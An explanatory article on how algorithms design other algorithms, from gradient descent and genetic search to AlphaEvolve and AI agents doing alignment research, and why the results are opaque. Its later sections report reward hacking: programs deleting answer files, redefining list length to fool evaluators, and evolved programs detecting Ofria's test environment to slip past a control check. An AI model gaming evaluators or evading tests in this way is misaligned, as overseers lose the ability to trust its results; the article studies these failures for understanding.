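# Unpredictability in decision systems produced by other algorithms

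## What does it mean for one algorithm to produce another?

An automated decision system takes in facts about a case, such as the figures on a loan application or the pixels of a camera image, and returns a decision. Its decision rule is the mapping from inputs to decisions. For decades programmers wrote these rules themselves. In many systems now in use, they instead wrote an outer algorithm, a program that tries out candidate rules, scores them on data and keeps the changes that improve the score. The bank or carmaker then installs the finished rule that this program produces. The people who ran the process may have all of the rule's code and parameters and still not know how it reaches its decisions, or what it will do with a case unlike those it has processed.

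The idea of one algorithm producing another is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate sixty people might take fifty years to complete a program that could pass for a person in written conversation. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a simple "child" program and teaching it, and he described the teaching as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He also answered the objection that a computer completely governed by fixed rules cannot change its rules. He distinguished permanent rules, which direct the learning, from provisional rules, which change as the program learns.

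Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, draws the same distinction for modern machine learning, between the algorithm that guides the learning and the procedure that results. The learning algorithm may fit on a page and be clear to any engineer, even when no one can understand the procedure it produces. European law uses a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, which explains what counts as an AI system in the EU's AI Act, excludes programs that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons" and treats the ability to derive models from data as a mark of an AI system. The recital also covers systems that reason from knowledge written down by experts, so the legal distinction does not quite match the technical one.

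### A loan rule written by hand, and a learned one

*X-MATE* (Kingston) describes a loan rule of the older kind, which Hewlett-Packard and the University of Edinburgh built around 1991 for a large British building society. Too many of the society's borrowers were defaulting, and lending decisions rested almost entirely with local branch managers. The developers interviewed experienced staff at head office and turned their answers into if-then rules. One rule is roughly "if the applicant is about to become self-employed and expects a significant rise in income, then there is a high risk that the income will fall short." The interviews pointed to three kinds of borrower who stop paying: people careless with money, people whose income is likely to drop, and people who never meant to pay. Each resemblance to one of these profiles adds a risk score. The program compares the total with thresholds,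 which the society can move as its policy changes. Anyone who disputes a result can find the rule responsible and its score, and could in principle argue with the expert who suggested the rule.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) also uses a loan system as an example, but a learned one. Its developers collect records of earlier applicants, including their income, age, home address and whether they repaid on time. A learning algorithm finds correlations between the personal data and repayment, and the resulting system estimates the risk of each new applicant. The developers chose the general form of the model, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the numbers inside the model, so they only partly determined how the system solves the problem. Zednik considers this the method's great strength because it can find subtle solutions that no one would have thought to write down,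 but it also makes the system opaque.

The learned rule also usually uses more inputs. Traditional credit scores used a handful of variables such as income, employment history and repayment record, according to SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, whereas lenders can now add data on transactions and people's online traces. The benchmark model in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) was trained on loans from the American online lender Lending Club and had about 87 inputs. Its learning method, XGBoost, adds up the results of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A person could follow any single tree with patience, but the decision depends on the sum of all of them.

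Besold and Uckelman observe in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) that telling a rejected applicant the algorithm's output was "no" may give a reason for the refusal, but it doesn't explain how the refusal came about. Many countries require banks to tell customers why they were turned down. Yet in *Managing explanations* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, still described complex models as often difficult to explain.

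Even a program written entirely by people can be hard to understand. Creel gives the example of climate models, which grow over the years as scientists add new parts and get them to work together using fixes that have no principled basis. Eventually, there may be no one who understands the whole program.

### How training sets the numbers

The learned rules that cause the most trouble are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function, to the next layer. The first layer takes in the data and the last gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. A person, or sometimes another algorithm, chooses the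 hyperparameters before training. These include the number of neurons, how they connect, and how large a step each correction takes.

Training also needs an objective, a score for the outer algorithm to raise or lower, and training data, the examples on which it computes that score. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the standard method, gradient descent. For each weight, the outer algorithm calculates how steeply the objective would change if that weight moved a little. It then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats the process.

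The smallest possible case has one weight, *w*, with no bias and no activation function, so that the output is *w* times the input. Let there be a single training example with input 2 and target 1, and let the objective be the squared error, (2*w* − 1)². Its slope with respect to *w* is 4(2*w* − 1). Each step subtracts the slope times the step size, here 0.1, from the current weight. Starting from 0:

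| Step | Weight *w* | Output | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.0016 | −0.16 |

At the start the slope is −4, so the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4. The next correction is smaller because the output is already closer to 1, and it brings the weight to 0.48. Each further step would remove four fifths of the remaining error, so the weight would approach 0.5, where the output is exactly 1.

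A person chose the example, the squared error, the starting point and the step size, but not the 0.48, which was calculated from those choices. The choices matter a good deal, even the ones that don't appear in the finished rule. With a step size of 0.25, the weight would alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. With 0.3, every miss would be 40 per cent larger than the one before, and training would never settle. In a case this small, one can work this out by hand beforehand. With real networks, as Stein and Raidl note, people often guess the settings first and then adjust them by trial and error.

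The same update works for a network with billions of weights, the scale of today's large language models. Instead of one slope there is a long list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope can depend on the current values of all the other weights, so a change to one weight can alter the next correction to every other. The final value of any single weight results from many adjustments to different examples. The weight 0.48 can be described as roughly halving the input, but one weight among billions usually has no such short description, because what the network has learned is spread across many connections.

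A low error on the training data is weak evidence that a rule will work on new data, since a large network can nearly memorise its examples. Developers therefore keep some data out of training and use it to measure the finished rule, which is called a held-out test. If the result is good, they put the rule to use. If not, they change the hyperparameters and train again. Careful teams use a further set of examples to guide these changes, because repeatedly adjusting a rule in response to the same test gradually fits the rule to that test's examples.

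Even an honest held-out test covers only the kinds of input that someone collected. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* opens with an example from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes at a time while it recorded the view from a camera and his steering. The network then drove well until it came to a bridge, where it swerved and he had to grab the wheel. After testing it on many different images, he found that it relied on the grass along the roadside to steer, and there was no grass at the bridge. Testing it on more held-out pictures of grassy roads would probably not have exposed the fault. A difference between the inputs in use and those in training and testing is called distribution shift.

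### Opacity and unpredictability

Pomerleau's network was opaque, meaning that he could not explain how it reached its outputs, even though he had built it and had full access to it. It was also unpredictable, because he could not say in advance what it would do at a bridge, an input he had not yet tried. Opacity and unpredictability often occur together, and people conflate them in conversation, but either can occur alone.

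Stein and Raidl give the logistic map as an example of a system that is unpredictable without being opaque. Biologists use it as a simple model of how a population changes from one generation to the next. The whole program is one easily understood line that starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with *rx*(1 − *x*). With *r* = 4, starting at 0.51 gives 0.53049 after ten rounds, while starting at 0.52 gives 0.99577. Someone who knows the rule perfectly but knows the starting value only to two decimal places cannot predict where it will end up. Small differences roughly double on average with each round, so a forecast ten rounds further ahead needs a starting value about a thousand times more exact.

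In the reverse case, a lender might train a network of a million weights on past borrowers, all of whom repaid. The objective rewards a single answer, "approve", and after successful training the network gives that answer to every applicant within the range of the data. Although nobody has read the weights, a clerk can predict the output from the training data and the network's track record. The prediction is reliable only within that range, so it may fail for an applicant whose income is ten times the highest in the records.

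Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but can still partly predict what the pupil will do. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also accepted that the result of a learned process is not completely certain.

The two problems are linked because there are broadly two ways to forecast a system, reasoning from its mechanism and extrapolating from its record. When a system is opaque, users have only its record, which is more useful for familiar cases than for unfamiliar ones. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, illustrate the danger with an imagined security camera whose network flags an unarmed person as a threat. Users who do not know what causes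 such mistakes cannot set limits on the network's use that would prevent them. The error goes no further if a human checks the footage, but it may if the same network directs an autonomous weapon. The argument does not apply to every learned system, and Wood and Rebera allow that small models may be transparent because they contain so little.

### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

How opaque a system is depends on who is trying to understand it. The engineer, the bank teller and the applicant know different things about the same loan system and, as Zednik stresses, need to know different things. In 2016 Jenna Burrell sorted the causes of opacity into three kinds, which Besold and Uckelman summarise: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, the public's lack of the skill to read code, and a mismatch of scale between optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason.

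Secrecy is the simplest to fix, at least in principle. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge to the tool, the judges could not verify its method, which is a trade secret. They allowed its use with written warnings and ruled that it must not determine a sentence. Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if the owner disclosed how it works. When people lack the skill to understand a system, disclosure alone does little, but an expert can read the code for them.

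This discussion focuses on the mismatch of scale because it remains even when the owner has published everything and the readers are experts. People may not understand what a network has learned, and they may not understand how it learned it. The philosopher Florian Boge distinguished these two sides of the mismatch, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates his distinction.

In practice the three causes overlap. Wood and Rebera point out that an expert who could follow any part of a network may still be unable to get through all of it, and developers may replace a model with a retrained version before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that organisations can use the part of a system that really is too complex to understand as a reason to withhold things that outsiders would understand, such as the objective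 they set. They may even choose an opaque model where a transparent one would do nearly as well. The Lending Club loans suggest that this could happen, since readable models with ten inputs performed about as well on them as the benchmark, which used about 87.

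## How do algorithms design and tune other algorithms?

Gradient descent found the weight in the one-weight example, but a person chose the step size, the form of the network, the objective and the rule for making corrections. Engineers have since automated each of these choices, usually by adding an outer search loop around the training loop. Someone still has to decide what the outer loop may change and how it scores the results.

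### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a search that loosely imitates natural selection. It needs only a score for each candidate, not a slope, so it can work on things that gradient descent can't adjust directly, such as a list of yes-or-no choices or the text of a program.

Suppose a lender has six possible checks on an applicant and wants to know which of them to combine into a short rule. A string of six digits can represent each candidate rule, with 1 for a check that the rule uses and 0 for a check that it leaves out. The search goes like this:

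1. The program creates a population of, say, fifty random strings.
2. It scores each string, for instance by counting how many past borrowers the rule would have classified correctly.
3. It selects parents, giving strings with higher scores a better chance.
4. It crosses pairs of parents. Cutting 110100 and 001011 after the third digit and swapping the ends gives 110011 and 001100.
5. It mutates some of the offspring by flipping a digit at random, so 110011 might become 110111.
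6. The offspring replace the weaker strings, and the program goes back to scoring.

Crossover can combine useful parts from different parents. Mutation can restore options that the population has lost. For example, if every string has 0 in the fourth place, crossover alone can't bring the fourth check back. With six checks, the lender could try all 64 possible rules, but sixty checks allow more than a billion billion. A genetic algorithm tests only a tiny fraction of these and isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

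People choose the score, the population size, the mutation rate and the stopping point. They also choose how to encode a candidate, which limits what the search can find. In the lender's case, the encoding allows only six checks, so the search can't produce a candidate with seven.

Programs can evolve in the same way. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) traces this line of work from genetic programming in 1992 to AutoML-Zero in 2020, which built learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations.

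### Searching for settings and structures

Hyperparameter search automates the trial and error with which people usually set up training. Write *h* for the settings and *w*(*h*) for the parameters that training produces under those settings. Write *V* for the validation loss, which is the error on examples that training did not use. The search then tries to solve

minimise *V*(*w*(*h*)) over *h*

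This is a nested problem because the program has to run training and measure the result to find *V* for a single choice of *h*.

The one-weight network can show how this works. Keep its training example (input 2, target 1) and its starting weight of 0, add a validation example with input 3 and target 1.3, allow two training steps, and try four step sizes:

| Step size | Weight after two steps | Training error | Validation error |
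|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.1296 | 0.1156 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.0016 | 0.0196 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.69 |

The search keeps 0.1, even though 0.125 fits the training example perfectly. Testing the result on held-out data would require a third set of data.

Each row of such a table requires a training run. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) compares its own training method with well-tuned alternatives. Tuning took 15 trials per problem for methods where only the step size varied, and 1,000 for a method with several more settings. For a very large network, even 15 full runs may be infeasible.

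The same formula covers the structure of a network if *h* lists the number of layers, their sizes and the connections between them. Layers come in whole numbers, so there is no slope to follow directly, but a program can sample structures at random or evolve them with a genetic algorithm. People still choose the permitted parts, the validation data and how much computing to use.

### Learning the learning rule

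Hyperparameter search can change the step size but not the correction rule, which subtracts the slope times the step size from each weight. VeLO replaced that rule with a small neural network that takes in the slopes and other facts about the training run and outputs a correction for each weight. Metz and colleagues trained this network on a wide variety of small learning problems. They repeatedly made small random changes to its parameters, used it to train a model from start to finish, and moved the parameters in the directions that lowered the final loss. Training the network took about 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

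On all 83 test problems, VeLO trained models faster without tuning than Adam, a standard hand-written method, did with a tuned step size. On about half of them, it was more than four times as fast. Because VeLO's objective counted only the loss at the end of training, the loss could level off or even rise partway through.

Instead of nudging a learning rule at random, an algorithm can improve it by calculating a meta-gradient, the slope of the final result with respect to the rule's own parameters. In the one-weight network, a single correction from 0 with step size *s* gives a weight of 4*s* and a squared error of (8*s* − 1)². The slope of that error with respect to *s* is 16(8*s* − 1), which is −3.2 when *s* is 0.1. Because this slope is negative, a slightly larger step size would have left a smaller error, and an outer loop can raise *s* just as the inner loop raised *w*. The slope is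 zero when *s* is 0.125, where a single correction reaches the target.

DiscoRL applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system that chooses actions, called an agent, learns from rewards such as points in a video game. Experts normally write the objective as an equation that combines the rewards with the agent's predictions, such as its estimate of the points still to come. Oh et al. (*Nature*, 2025) replaced the equation with a neural network that they call the meta-network.

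The meta-network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets, and the agent adjusts its parameters towards them. The meta-network's own parameters start out random, so at first it pushes agents in random directions. A large population of agents, each in its own game, learns from these targets. The outer algorithm then estimates how well the agents are doing, calculates the meta-gradient through their updates, and adjusts the meta-network so that the next updates help more. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

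In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al.) tested the idea on a smaller scale, using toy environments to discover a rule that could also train agents to play Atari games. The DiscoRL researchers instead used the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark to discover a rule, Disco57. They then added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, to discover another rule, Disco103.

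On Atari, Disco103 matched or beat objectives designed by people, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026). Although the agents in such a test are new, the rule was discovered using those games, so results on unseen tasks are better evidence that it is a general learning method. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle Sokoban. The rules performed well even when the observations and available actions were radically different from those used in discovery. Performance also improved as the researchers increased the number and variety of environments.

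In a small-scale comparison in *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), DQN, a hand-written algorithm from 2015, scored higher than Disco103 on four of six tasks. DiscoRL's researchers had developed the rule for different conditions. Gaspard's agents were small, saw no images, and trained for 4 million steps, whereas agents in the original discovery process trained for at least 20 million. Still, a buyer with a small problem can't assume that the discovered rule would be the better choice. How such a rule works when an agent has a teammate that is also learning is an open question, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*.

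People chose the training games for DiscoRL, and in the main experiment Gaspard tried to automate that choice too by training a new meta-network on sixteen artificial games generated by random neural networks. The trained meta-network taught agents better than its untrained starting version did on all 26 evaluation games, but it fell short of DQN on most of them. The process still involved a good deal of human selection, since Gaspard designed the family of random games and kept only those where a standard algorithm could beat simple fixed patterns of action.

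### Language models that rewrite programs

Random mutation works poorly on ordinary code because most random edits stop a program from running. A language model trained on human code can suggest edits that make sense. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) builds an evolutionary search around this ability. The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program, which can be quite naive, along with an evaluator that runs any candidate and returns a score. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) sets out the loop:

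1. A database of earlier programs supplies a parent to improve, sometimes with other good programs for reference.
2. A prompt builder combines these programs and their scores with the description of the task.
3. The language model writes a set of changes, each giving a piece of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The database stores the program, ranks its contents by measures such as score and diversity, and deletes some programs if it is full.

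*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. The language model's parameters stay fixed.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems in 2025. It matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in a fifth. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up part of the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Google's engineers were regularly using it to design their next AI chips. It became generally available to Google Cloud customers that July, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

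An example from encryption shows in more detail what the search does and what people do. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this takes roughly a hundred to a hundred thousand times as much computing and memory as ordinary work. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) started from code that experts had already optimised for Google's chips. They wrote prompts describing the encryption methods and the hardware, and built an evaluator that rejected programs with wrong answers and scored the rest by their running time on real chips.

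Bootstrapping is an operation that refreshes encrypted data so that calculation can continue. Within 24 hours, using 100 chips, the search cut the time it takes from 10 milliseconds to 4. The gains were smaller for a different encryption scheme, with one operation running 1.31 times as fast and another 1.18 times. The largest improvement came from deleting a conversion between number formats, which was unnecessary because the numbers only ran from 0 to 255 and the original format could already hold them. A programmer still reviews the winning program before adding it to the code library, because nobody has solved the problem of automatically checking that it is equivalent to the old one.

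### How much the search itself contributes

The encryption code is faster regardless of how the search found it, but several studies in 2026 give reasons to doubt that the evolutionary part of the search is responsible for such results.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method and problem. The first method asked a language model for many programs independently and kept the best. The second also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts could change, but they give little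 reason to think that its extra complexity helped much.

The way people posed the problem did make a difference. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The prompt also affected how often ShinkaEvolve found a particular strong solution for packing circles into a square. It did so in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three with minimal hints.

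Experts using AlphaEvolve spent months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). Part of the difficulty is reward hacking, since a carelessly designed evaluator may give high scores to programs that don't solve the problem. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues spent less than $30 on computing for each case of a problem about graphs, and settled three cases exactly. But they had first restated the problem in terms of grids of zeros and ones, which language models handle better than graphs, and designed a reward with large bonuses for equalling or beating the best result so far.

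Comparisons between search methods can also be unreliable, because two runs of the same method can end with very different scores. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three methods forty times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud computers, EvoX ranked last of the three methods by average score but first when each method was judged by the best of its forty runs. Researchers often report only one run, so they may well identify the wrong method as best.

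In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) classified every edit in 121 runs. The most common edits adjusted numbers in an existing program, which amounts to a less efficient form of hyperparameter tuning. About 30 per cent of the lines the language models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The researchers also rescored programs written for programming-contest problems on private test cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they attempted, so their improvements on the public cases did not carry over to the private ones. The best score at the end of a search therefore doesn't reliably show how well a program will do on a held-out test.

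It also helps to check how good the starting program was. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new records at a cost of $28, but the simple starting program had beaten all ten old records before the language model made any changes. The model's rewrites then raised the total score across all twelve targets from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1 per cent.

### AI agents that devise training methods

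In AlphaEvolve the language model edits programs inside a fixed loop. AI agents can take over more of a researcher's work by reading earlier studies, deciding what to try and running the experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and following instructions hidden in a document.

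Four agents first write a survey of the relevant research. Five others then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, picks a training method, describes it in a short paper and writes the code. After a monitor approves the code, the agent has about 30 minutes on one chip to train the target model. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes to a forum where the other agents can read it and reuse the code. The agents continue for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving.

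The researchers chose the ten faults, the target models, the computing budget, the benchmarks and the way to combine the benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method has closed. It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another gives 30 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 50. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents can't do well by fixing only the easiest part of a problem. The rules also forbade training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

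For each of the ten faults, the top-ranked method improved on the original model in a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods that the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Most of the methods were not very original, though. Of those meant to correct the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98 per cent used an established approach, training the model on its own better answers.

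Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It shows how much agents can try in a day, but it doesn't establish that they have better ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

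In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt produced a model that scored 65 per cent on a test covering the same ten faults. The released version of Opus, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. A model can thus do a useful part of training its successor, at least for faults that people can already measure.

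### What the designers still know

After a hyperparameter search, designers can still write down the whole training procedure, including the settings, but their only reason for the chosen values is the low validation loss. The result of a genetic algorithm is harder to explain. Its records may show every parent of the winning candidate, but some of the winner's parts may have survived only because they were next to useful ones.

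In DiscoRL, the rule that trains the agent is itself a neural network, called the meta-network. Designers of an ordinary network can read the learning algorithm that trained it, but explaining why a DiscoRL agent learned a certain behavior may require interpreting the meta-network as well as the agent.

AlphaEvolve can return ordinary code, which its users may understand better than a network, even if they never find out why the language model suggested a particular line. With automated researchers, people can read the training method but not necessarily understand the model it produces, because gradient descent sets the model's weights even when a paper explains exactly how to train it. Chen and colleagues made the agents write each short paper before seeing any results, and a second monitor rejected papers that differed materially from the code.

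Another problem is that the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. Benchmarks reduce this risk for the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study, but they give less protection where no one yet has a reliable way to measure success.

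## Why does automated search find solutions its designers did not foresee?

A search algorithm keeps whatever raises the objective. It uses only the score, the encoding of the candidates and the conditions in which it tests them. If a candidate scores well because of a quirk of the hardware, a bug in a simulator or a gap in the scoring, the search keeps it just as it would keep a good design. Often the designers did not know about the quirk, bug or gap, so they had no reason to rule it out.

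Engineers working by hand seldom arrive at such solutions because they have to keep their designs manageable. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how they usually do this. They break a system into parts that they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts can affect each other, and then treat the assembled parts as single units in a larger design. In most digital chips, for example, a clock makes every part wait until the signals have settled, so a designer can treat each signal as 0 or 1 and ignore the voltages in between. These restrictions rule out a huge number of circuits that would work, but without them nobody could do the design on paper. A search that tests each candidate and evaluates only the result doesn't need these restrictions.

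### A circuit that depended on its own chip

In a 1997 paper, Thompson reports an experiment that left the restrictions out. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbours and combines them with a simple logical operation. Thompson used one corner of the chip, 10 cells by 10, and wrote its configuration as a string of 1,800 bits. A genetic algorithm bred a population of 50 such strings. It tested each circuit by loading it into the real chip and measuring the output, rather than by simulating it.

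The task was to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this trivial, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought a hundred cells could not do the task.

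For each candidate, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and recorded the output voltage. The score was roughly the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to adjust it so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output got zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits. He had also tried scoring only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, but those experiments failed because that score did not reward very small improvements.

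The best circuit in the first generation output 5 volts regardless of the tone. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the output then switched cleanly between 5 volts and 0. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

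Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the circuit. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed if the score didn't fall. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connecting path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of them severely reduced performance, even though no other cell used its output.

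These cells must have affected their neighbours by some other route. Thompson suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. The circuit's complete configuration was not enough to explain its behaviour, because some of that behaviour came from physical effects that a configuration doesn't include. A designer who treats the cells as logic gates would ignore those effects. The genetic algorithm could use them because it scored each circuit on the physical chip.

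The circuit worked for some tones not used in training. It gave a steady 5 volts for every tone tested above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 for every one below 1.6, which left a good margin around the two training tones. It also worked perfectly within the temperature range of the run, which spanned about 10 degrees Celsius, but not outside it. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb, one of the two outputs became unsteady, and the same happened when he cooled it to 23.5 by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit had no clock, so its only reference for time was the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

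He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The score of the best circuit fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new position, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. The dependence on one patch of silicon was fairly easy to correct with the search still available, but an engineer who had kept only the winning circuit would have had a faulty one in the new position.

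Thompson proposed scoring circuits under the conditions in which they would be used. He planned to take about ten chips from separate batches, hold them at different temperatures, vary their supply voltages, and score each candidate circuit on its performance across all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He hoped this would produce a circuit that worked on any chip of the same type, but warned that success wasn't certain because no set of trials could include every combination of conditions.

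### Gaps in scores and simulators

Most searches run entirely in software, where the quirks come from other people's code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scoring each changed version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files. The test counted a missing file as a perfect match, so that candidate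 and all the others then received perfect scores.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a difficult search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator calculated the force on the aircraft and gave better scores for gentler stops. Some candidates produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, although a real landing with that much force would have been disastrous.

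The third case shows how a search can get past a test that its designer built to control it. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy as usual elsewhere.

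Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but some programs then evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main environment. He finally solved the problem by measuring copying rates in the main environment itself and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

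None of these programs recognized that it was being tested. The test deleted the variants it could detect, and the others multiplied. This is another reason to distrust a good result on a test that also guided the search, even when nothing in the system can deceive anyone.

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 stories from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories are weak evidence of how often such things happen. The researchers could explain most of the surprises once they had looked closely, which was not true of Thompson's unconnected cells. The loophole they had missed was often a single line of code.

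### Reward hacking in program search

Language models have made this kind of reward hacking more inventive, because a model that can write clever programs can also find clever ways to exploit the evaluator.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how eleven mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. Reward hacking was a frequent cause of failure. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the evaluator has to handle whatever a candidate program returns. One candidate returned a new type of list for which it had redefined "length", so an evaluator that checked the list's length would get whatever number the program's code supplied.

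Search can also exploit subtler flaws in how solutions to mathematical problems are checked. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes evaluators that checked a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, at only a limited number of points. A function could pass these checks and still be negative between the points. The search also exploited unreliable answers when an evaluator relied on a cheap language model.

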